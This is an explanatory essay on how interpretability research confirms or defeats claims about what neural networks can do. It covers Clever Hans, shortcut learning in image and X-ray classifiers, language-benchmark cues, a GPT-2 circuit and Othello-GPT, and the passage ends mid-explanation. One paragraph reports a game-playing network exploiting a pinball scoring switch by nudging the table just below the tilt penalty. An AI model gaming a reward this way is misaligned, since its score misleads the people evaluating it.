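# When Interpretability Confirms or Overturns What a Neural Network's Behavior Suggests It Can Do

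## What is a competence attribution, and how could a look inside defeat it?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. People judge networks mostly by what they do. If a network labels photographs of horses correctly, people say it can recognize horses. If it returns the right sums, they say it can add, and if it names the capital of Peru, they say it knows the capital of Peru. Each of these statements is a competence attribution, a claim based on a system's behavior that the system has an ability. Interpretability research examines the computations inside a trained network, and some of its findings are evidence for or against these claims.

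The difficulty of getting from behavior to ability is older than computers, and the standard example of it is a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He seemed to read German, tell the time, give the weekday of any date and pick the discordant note out of a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Many people suspected a trick. But Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no trickery. Much of the public took this to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had not said so.

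Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then ran several weeks of experiments, which he reports in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In the addition test, for instance, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Then they repeated the problem with the answer known. Pfungst interleaved the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or moody.

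| Task | Right answers when the questioner did not know the answer | Right answers when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans was getting information from the questioner. To find out which sense he was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. He did just as well when Pfungst did not speak the question, so sound played no part.

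Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. People who asked Hans a question bent forward very slightly to look at his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the questioner and one the horse, checked that the jerk came before Hans stopped. The readings were inconsistent for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, but Pfungst got better proof by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

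Investigators exposed Hans without looking inside the horse. They tested his behavior under conditions in which doing arithmetic and watching the questioner would lead to different answers. Yet people often cite Hans when they argue for looking inside machines. Grzankowski (2024) does so in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, and worries that language models (networks that produce text) may be a bit like him. On its own, the story supports better behavioral tests at least as much as it supports looking inside.

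But Grzankowski has another reason for looking inside. When a child passes a psychological test, the tester already knows a lot about how similar children's brains are to adults' brains, which makes strange alternative explanations unlikely. Testers of a language model have no comparable knowledge, and they know that the model was trained on enormous amounts of text, possibly including the test. Pfungst was also lucky that his cue came from outside the horse, so he could block it with blinders. A shortcut entirely inside a system may be much harder to detect from outside, because the tester has to guess what it is before designing a test on which the shortcut would fail.

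### Performance, competence and defeaters

The usual terms for the gap between what Hans did and what his admirers concluded come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, with their false starts and memory lapses. Firestone later applied the distinction to comparisons of people with machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Because it is partly in dispute whether machines know anything, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms without referring to knowledge in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

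Performance and competence can occur without each other. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Language models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of competence. Around 2024 they were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how models receive the word, perhaps as the three chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters. It likens the failure more to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe a subtler case from Hu and Frank, who compared two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. One test asked a model which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and the other checked which sentence the model treats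 as more probable. Models often did better on the second test, presumably because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity.

A competence attribution is a defeasible inference. Performance is a reason to believe that a network has the competence, but further information can remove that reason. Grzankowski, Keeling and their co-authors treat attributions of some mental states to language models the same way, as reasonable defaults that stand until someone finds a defeater.

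The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, which *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates with an example about swans. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an undercutting defeater, because it means that Herbert's word no longer supports his claim. It is not a reason to think the claim false, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. For abilities, a rebutting defeater is evidence that the system lacks the ability, and an undercutting defeater is evidence that its behavior does not support the attribution, which may still be true.

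Pfungst's results both undercut and rebut the claim that Hans could do arithmetic. Once the head jerk explains his right answers, they are no longer evidence of arithmetic, because Hans would have given them whether or not he could add. This undercuts the claim but leaves open the possibility, however unlikely, that Hans could add and never needed to. His failures on sums when nobody else knew the answer rebut the claim. They count against even that possibility, since he had every chance to add and could expect bread or carrots for a right answer.

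Von Osten's side replied that Hans noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and deliberately answered wrongly. On this account, the performance failed but the competence was intact. Such explanations can be legitimate, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that they need evidence of their own, or they will rescue any theory from any result. Here the evidence pointed the other way, since Hans tapped 14 for 3 plus 4 even though Pfungst knew the answer.

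Looking inside a system can produce both kinds of defeater. Suppose a network gets full marks on a test of two-digit sums. If researchers find all the test questions and their answers stored inside it, they have an undercutting defeater, because the full marks no longer show that the network can add, although a mechanism for adding might exist elsewhere in it. If they trace every route from question to answer and find only stored answers, they have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny that the network can add.

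Two other results would leave the attribution at least partly intact. Researchers might find a general procedure that carries digits and works for numbers of any length the network can take in, which would confirm the attribution. Or they might find a real procedure that breaks down above 100, which would narrow the attribution from "it can add", as the test suggested, to "it can add small numbers". Hans's case involved a somewhat similar revision. He lost credit for arithmetic but gained credit for seeing movements that a circus manager had missed.

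Finding that a network uses an unfamiliar method does not by itself defeat a competence attribution. If a network added numbers by a general procedure that no human uses, Millière and Rathkopf would still count it as competent. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a network must use a human method to be competent.

How much a finding about mechanism matters depends partly on what it is to have a mental state or capacity. Interpretationism is the view that a system has a mental state if attributing that state to it is part of the best interpretation of its behavior. Grzankowski and colleagues mention two versions of this view. David Lewis and Donald Davidson hold that to have a mind is to be interpretable as broadly rational and broadly right about the world, while Daniel Dennett holds that an attribution is justified if it has predictive power.

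Internal realism here means the view that having a mental state also requires internal states of the right kind, playing the right causal role. Hilary Putnam used the same name for an unrelated view about truth. Grzankowski leans toward internal realism in the sense used here, holding that how a system carries out a process matters to whether it is intelligent. If internal realism is right, a machine that converses by looking up stored replies, like the one in Ned Block's thought experiment, could behave exactly like a thinker without being one.

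### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, f is the fixed function and a is the output that goes on to the next layer. The numbers that a network computes internally while it processes one input are its activations. One run from input to output is a forward pass.

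Training sets the weights. An algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. No programmer chose the weights, so nobody can learn how the trained network does its task by reading the program's design.

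Most language models are networks of a type called the transformer. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training teaches them to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

To write a sentence, the model makes a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps for each new token.

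A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts out the same wherever the token occurs, and every layer updates it based on the context. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a mix of information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might bring information about "class" to the position of "it". Each layer has several heads working in parallel, usually followed by a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately.

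### Maps, probes and interventions

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is". If the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", three tools can help find out why.

An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. A simple way to make one is to blank out one word at a time and record how far the probability of "are" falls. A large drop for "keys" and a small one for "cabinet" would suggest that the model relied on the right noun. For an image classifier, the scores go to pixels or regions, and researchers can display them as a heat map over the picture. The map does not show what the network computed from the parts that mattered. "Keys" could score high because the network detected a plural subject, or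 because it learned an association with that particular word.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the model's activations. To build one for this case, researchers label the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, run the sentences through the model and record the activations at some layer. They train the probe to predict the label from these activations and then test it on sentences it has not seen. If it does well, that layer contains information about the subject's number.

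It does not follow that the model uses the information. The activations are computed from the input, so they can carry information about it that never affects the output. Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it.

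An intervention directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers change or delete some activations during a forward pass, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. To test subject-verb agreement, they would remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model uses that information, it should start making verb errors. Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing the number information did impair the model's agreement. Pfungst took the same step with Hans when he stopped timing other people's head movements and began making them himself.

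With enough interventions, researchers can try to isolate a circuit, the part of the network that causes a given behavior, and work out what it computes. Interventions, like probes, can mislead, but a claim that a network uses some piece of information needs at least evidence from interventions.

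## Do classifiers that give the right answers use the right features?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without horses. Developers usually train it on one part of a collection of labeled examples and test it on the rest. Testing on unseen examples can expose a classifier that memorized its answers, but not one that relies on quirks of the collection, because those appear in both parts. If the horse photographs share a feature unrelated to horses, a classifier can pass the test by detecting that feature.

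A feature of this kind is called a shortcut feature, and learning to rely on one is called shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates shortcut learning with what many researchers call Clever Hans behavior.

### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that learns how to weigh engineer-designed statistics about small patches of an image. The two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier, where 100 means ranking every picture with a horse above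 every picture without one.

The team then made attribution maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's output score and works backward. Each unit's share of the score goes to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the whole score lies spread over the pixels:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x),

where f(x) is the score for image x and each R is the share of one of its d pixels. On a picture of a horse and rider, most of the network's score came from the horse and rider. Most of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from the lower left corner, which held a source tag, a line of text marking the photographer's copyright.

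The pictures were downloaded automatically from the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often carried such watermarks. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermarks, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade, on about a fifth of the horse images.

To test whether the tag made the difference, the researchers edited it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. The researchers then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it labeled the car a horse once the tag was added.

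To see how common this was, they computed maps for all the horse pictures and used an algorithm to sort similar maps into groups, which produced four. In one group the score came from the horse and rider, and in another it came from wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it came from the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The map raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the tag, and a behavioral test confirmed it. Anyone could have run that test without the map, but only after thinking of the tag. The classifier's right answers on tagged pictures are therefore weak evidence that it recognized a horse, since it might have given them with no horse in view. The test also rebuts the broad claim that the classifier recognizes horses, because it missed a clearly visible horse and reported one in a picture of a car. It may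 still recognize some horses, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier did use the animal in some of those.

Although its map for horses had shown no shortcut, the neural network did use one for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. People who inspected the maps by eye had missed this, and the shortcut emerged only when the algorithm grouped the maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

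### Chest X-rays inside and outside the hospital

Researchers can often check whether a medical classifier relies on shortcuts by testing it on data from another hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

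The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, would score 0.861 on the combined test.

To check that networks exploit such differences, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

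| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at each training hospital, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, while its score in Indiana stayed lower.

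All of this evidence is behavioral. Zech and colleagues made attribution maps, but for a separate network trained to identify the hospital. It was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both training hospitals. Its maps often highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, though most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. The maps therefore show that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used the token.

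The study gives reason to doubt that 0.931 measures how well the network detects pneumonia, but not that the network can detect it at all. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients from the same hospital, yet the network still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Finer shortcuts could explain part of those scores. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its ward X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The Indiana figure is rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

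Two years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. The teams had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account published by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. A network trained on such data can classify every training image correctly by learning to tell the sources apart.

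DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network. Their positives were 408 X-rays collected online, many of them cut from scientific articles, and their negatives came from the NIH. They trained a second set of networks on images from a single region of Spain, hoping for fewer confounds. The two versions had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on unseen images from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on each other's images. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance.

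The drop could have causes other than reliance on the wrong features, and the team tested several. Simpler networks showed the same drop, as did networks scored only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that the outside images were just harder.

Attribution maps, which suggest what a network is using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and a healthy patient. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two for the healthy patient. For the COVID-19 patient it fell only to about 99%, so the network was not relying on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

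The networks' drop in accuracy at a new hospital first undercut their near-perfect scores, and the look inside the networks and the swap experiment explained the drop. Together, these results rebut the claim that the networks detect COVID-19 accurately wherever they are used. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They allow that some did because another network, which they trained to make negative X-rays look positive, changed the lungs as well as the markers.

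Their work also shows that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks can read a patient's sex from an X-ray taken at any hospital, so if the same sex has more COVID-19 at both the original hospital and the new one, the shortcut will work at both. Zech and colleagues describe a worse example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well on every hospital's archived X-rays and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they haven't been given a tube yet. Looking inside the network could reveal this shortcut when an ordinary test at another hospital would not.

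### Texture and shape

A classifier that relies on fur to identify cats is harder to fault than one that relies on a watermark to identify horses, because fur is part of the animal.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network at the time. After the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on images with scrambled textures, its figure rose to about 81%.

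This test was purely behavioral, and it mostly changed how the ability is described. The networks could still label ordinary photographs of cats, but the test rebutted the assumption that they did so by shape, as people do. Relying on texture has practical drawbacks, and *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* connects it with poor performance on distorted images, but texture is still evidence from the animal itself.

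Like maps, behavioral tests can mislead about which features a network uses. The finding about texture, for example, is now disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflicting pictures force a choice between cues, so they cannot measure how much a network depends on each. When they instead suppressed shape, texture and color separately, they found that the networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline.

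### Word overlap and the word "not"

Language benchmarks contain shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* describes systems that see only the second sentence and still clearly outperform always guessing the most common answer. The wording of the second sentence must therefore contain clues to some of the answers.

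McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that classifiers were using a shortcut and answering "implied" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. In MNLI, the standard training collection, examples that fit this rule outnumbered the exceptions by about eight to one. The researchers wrote test items on which the rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" paired with "The doctor paid the actor". The second sentence uses only words from the first but reverses who paid whom.

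BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the new items where the rule gives the wrong answer, BERT and three other systems mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the systems were consistently applying a wrong rule. These results came from behavior alone, without examining the systems' internals. They made the 84% less convincing, because word overlap could have produced many of those right answers, and they contradicted the claim that the systems could tell who paid whom in sentences like these.

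Niven and Kao (2019) found something similar in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. The task was to pick the assumption that makes an argument work. In one item, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that all other search engines do.

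BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. That seemed too good to Niven and Kao, so they looked for cues in the wording. They found that the word "not" was more common in correct options than in wrong ones. BERT still reached 71% when they gave it only the two options, without the claim or the reason. They then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which reversed the correct answer. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct option becomes the one in which all other search engines redirect to Google. Each option was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone could not predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

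That score came from a BERT retrained on the balanced items, so it had a fair chance to learn the task properly. The first result, with the options alone, undercuts the 77% as evidence that BERT could do the task. The second is evidence that it could not, at least when trained on the one or two thousand arguments the task supplied.

BERT is now an older model. Millière and Buckner report that leading language models match or exceed people on many benchmarks, including graduate-level science. But they still see a risk that models give right answers for the wrong reasons, because small changes to a task can make performance collapse.

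### Is the benchmark to blame?

One can defend the classifiers by blaming the tests. Training rewards a system for predicting labels, and a source tag helps predict the label "horse" if a fifth of the horse pictures have one and other pictures do not. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that connecting horses with a source tag is "completely valid" within such a dataset. On this view, the horse classifier did what it was trained to do, and the people who assembled the pictures are at fault.

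This defense seems right about blame, but it doesn't show that the classifier can recognize horses. People who said it could meant horses in general, with or without a copyright notice. If the benchmark rewards detecting the notice as well as recognizing horses, a high score is weak evidence of horse recognition, and the defense concedes this.

McCoy and colleagues retrained their systems with added examples that broke the word-overlap rule, and the systems improved greatly. The systems' original failure therefore came largely from the training data and does not show that systems of this kind cannot learn the ability. BERT's failure on the balanced arguments is harder to attribute to the training data.

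Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. DeGrave told the Allen School that a network might infer that a patient is elderly and therefore at higher risk of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", since the disease was more common in older patients. Age is good evidence if the task is to estimate who is ill. But a doctor who expects the network to report only on the patient's lungs may count age twice, once through the network's output and again in their own assessment.

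Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that scored above human level at a video pinball game and found that its maps gave no weight to the flippers. The network nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, gently enough never to trigger the tilt penalty. It was good at the video game, but a physical table would probably have tilted after a few such shoves, so its high score is little evidence of skill at pinball as people ordinarily play it.

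### Shortcuts without labels, and shortcuts inside language models

Models trained without labels can also rely on the wrong features, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Such models learn to represent images so that similar ones end up close together, and other developers build classifiers on top of these representations. Attribution maps showed that one model treated X-rays as similar partly because they shared written annotations. Another model, meant to spot defects in manufactured goods, relied on fine-grained pixel noise. A behavioral test again confirmed what the maps had shown, as the model missed more defects once the researchers changed how they resized the images. These flaws matter in practice because every classifier built on a flawed model can inherit them.

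Recent work on language models traces shortcuts to parts of the network as well as to the input. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut by making certain actors' names coincide with good or bad film reviews in the training data. They found attention heads that responded to the names and pushed the model toward a classification before it had processed the rest of the review. Switching those heads off reduced the names' effect on the classification.

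*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier's reliance on a shortcut can hide its ability to do the intended task. The researchers trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test, the classifier got the profession right only about 62% of the time, mostly because it was sorting by gender. The researchers then broke the model's activations down into features that people can interpret and deleted those related to gender. Accuracy on professions rose to about 88% without any retraining.

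The classifier's poor score on the first test seemed to refute the claim that it could recognize professions. The intervention largely overturned that conclusion by showing that the classifier had learned a good deal about professions, but its gender features had been masking this. Behavior alone could hardly have revealed it, because with the gender shortcut in place, the classifier behaved much like one that had learned only gender.

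### "John gave a bottle of milk to"

In nearly all of these cases the system failed some test, either before researchers examined its internals or soon after. The next case began with a success. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences containing two names. One such sentence starts with John and Mary going to the shops and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one more than 99% of the time, which might suggest that it understands who is giving and who is receiving.

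Using interventions, the researchers isolated a circuit of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of this preference. As Grzankowski recounts, its main parts carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They find the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". They pick up that record from the second "John" and use it to steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of the name.
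3. Name mover heads also work at "to". They search the sentence for names and copy what they find into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, they copy "Mary".

The circuit finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. These steps don't depend on the verb "gave" or on who gives and who receives. If the sentence ended with "John was given a bottle of milk by", the steps would still produce "Mary", although she would now be the giver.

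The mechanism thus gives reason to doubt that correct completions show a grasp of indirect objects, even though the model had failed no test. It also predicts that errors should be more common when "Mary" appears twice as well, because the circuit should then favor her less. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last part, leaving the grammar of that part unchanged. The model then preferred "John" in about 23% of cases, up from less than 1%.

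This does not show that language models lack grammatical competence in general. The circuit explains one behavior of one small model, and a model that can succeed here by counting names might still compute grammatical structure where counting fails. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that some language models do. Researchers have found circuits for subject-verb agreement, and others for linking a word like "what" to the distant place in the sentence where it belongs, as in "What did Mary say that John bought?" In another study, models trained only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent still applied the agreement rule correctly when many words separated them, which they could not have done by matching the verb to the nearest noun.

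## Does a transformer trained only on game moves represent the board?

Looking inside GPT-2 small weakened the case that it grasps indirect objects, but similar work has mostly strengthened the case that another small transformer, trained on records of the board game Othello, represents the board. This network almost always predicts legal moves, which suggests that it keeps track of the board. But its input is only a list of moves, so its success might come from surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations between moves that doesn't involve a board.

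### Why legal moves depend on the board

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one enemy disc between itself and another disc of the player's color, along a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The player then flips the trapped discs to that color. A player who cannot trap anything has to pass.

Suppose the rows are A to H and the columns 1 to 8, with black discs starting on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White answers at E6, which traps the black disc on E5 and turns it white. The game record is now "C5, E6", which includes neither D5 nor E5, although the discs on both squares have changed color.

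To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to know who owns the discs along every line leading away from the square being played. Moves elsewhere may have flipped any of those discs several times. The player can work out who owns them from the record of moves, but only by replaying the captures or finding a substitute for that.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in records of Othello games. They gave it neither the rules nor a board. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, which are filled from the start. Nothing about the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4. A program generated the 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn.

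On games that were not in its training data, the transformer gave the highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network was reciting memorized games. Every game starts with one of four moves. They removed all the games that began with C5, a quarter of the possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the others. The new network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences that had never occurred in its training.

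This rules out recitation, but it does not show that the network tracks the board. The network could have learned correlations between mid-game moves that still hold in games with a new opening. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position, so some of the test positions had probably appeared in its training games. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had earlier gone further by prompting a chess transformer to test whether it could locate the pieces, but its evidence also came only from the network's outputs.

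The 0.01% figure is also lenient, because it counts only the network's first choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It stayed low but grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues next trained probes on the network's activations to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty.

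Li and colleagues began with linear probes, which can do very little computing. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each of the 512 activations by a fixed weight and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. Even at the best layer, the linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. The error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form too complicated to decode with a weighted sum.

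Later work overturned the second half of that conclusion. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. These probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found almost the same gap in a network they had trained themselves.

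A little algebra shows why such a small change matters so much. Let s be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose that the activations contain s and t, and that a linear probe answers "black" whenever

as + bt + d > 0,

for some fixed weights a, b and d. To be right about black discs it needs a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding these gives d > 0. To be right about white discs it needs a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, and adding these gives d < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can combine s and t, which is probably how the earlier probes succeeded.

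With this recoding, the network is better described as tracking which discs belong to the player about to move than as tracking which are black and which are white. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) call this point of view egocentric in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. It suits the task because the capture rule is the same for both players, so a network that distinguishes "mine" from "yours" can use the same rule on every turn without needing the colors. The finding revises the claim that the network represents the board but does not refute it, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can still recover the colors.

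The case also shows that a failed probe proves little. If research had stopped at the linear probes for black and white pieces, the obvious conclusion would have been that the network has no usable representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network by choosing categories that seem sensible to people.

### Editing the board

Accurate probes show that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. Both teams tested whether it does by changing the board encoded in the activations while keeping the list of moves the same.

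The position after black opens at C5 is small enough to work through by hand. White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. Now imagine that the disc on D5, which black has just captured, were still white. White could no longer play C6, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal, along with C4 and E6. With the method Nanda and colleagues used, an edit to produce this change would go as follows:

1. Give the network the record "C5", as usual.
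2. Take the direction for "mine" on D5, which is the list of weights that the linear probe uses for that answer. At every layer, add a multiple of it to the vector for the latest move: x′ = x + αp, where x is the vector, p the direction and α the strength of the edit.
3. Let the forward pass finish and take the network's five most probable moves, because five moves are legal on the edited board.
4. Compare them with B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Each illegal move on the network's list counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from it.

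If the model's predictions depend on the encoded board, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the three new moves, even though the real board has not changed.

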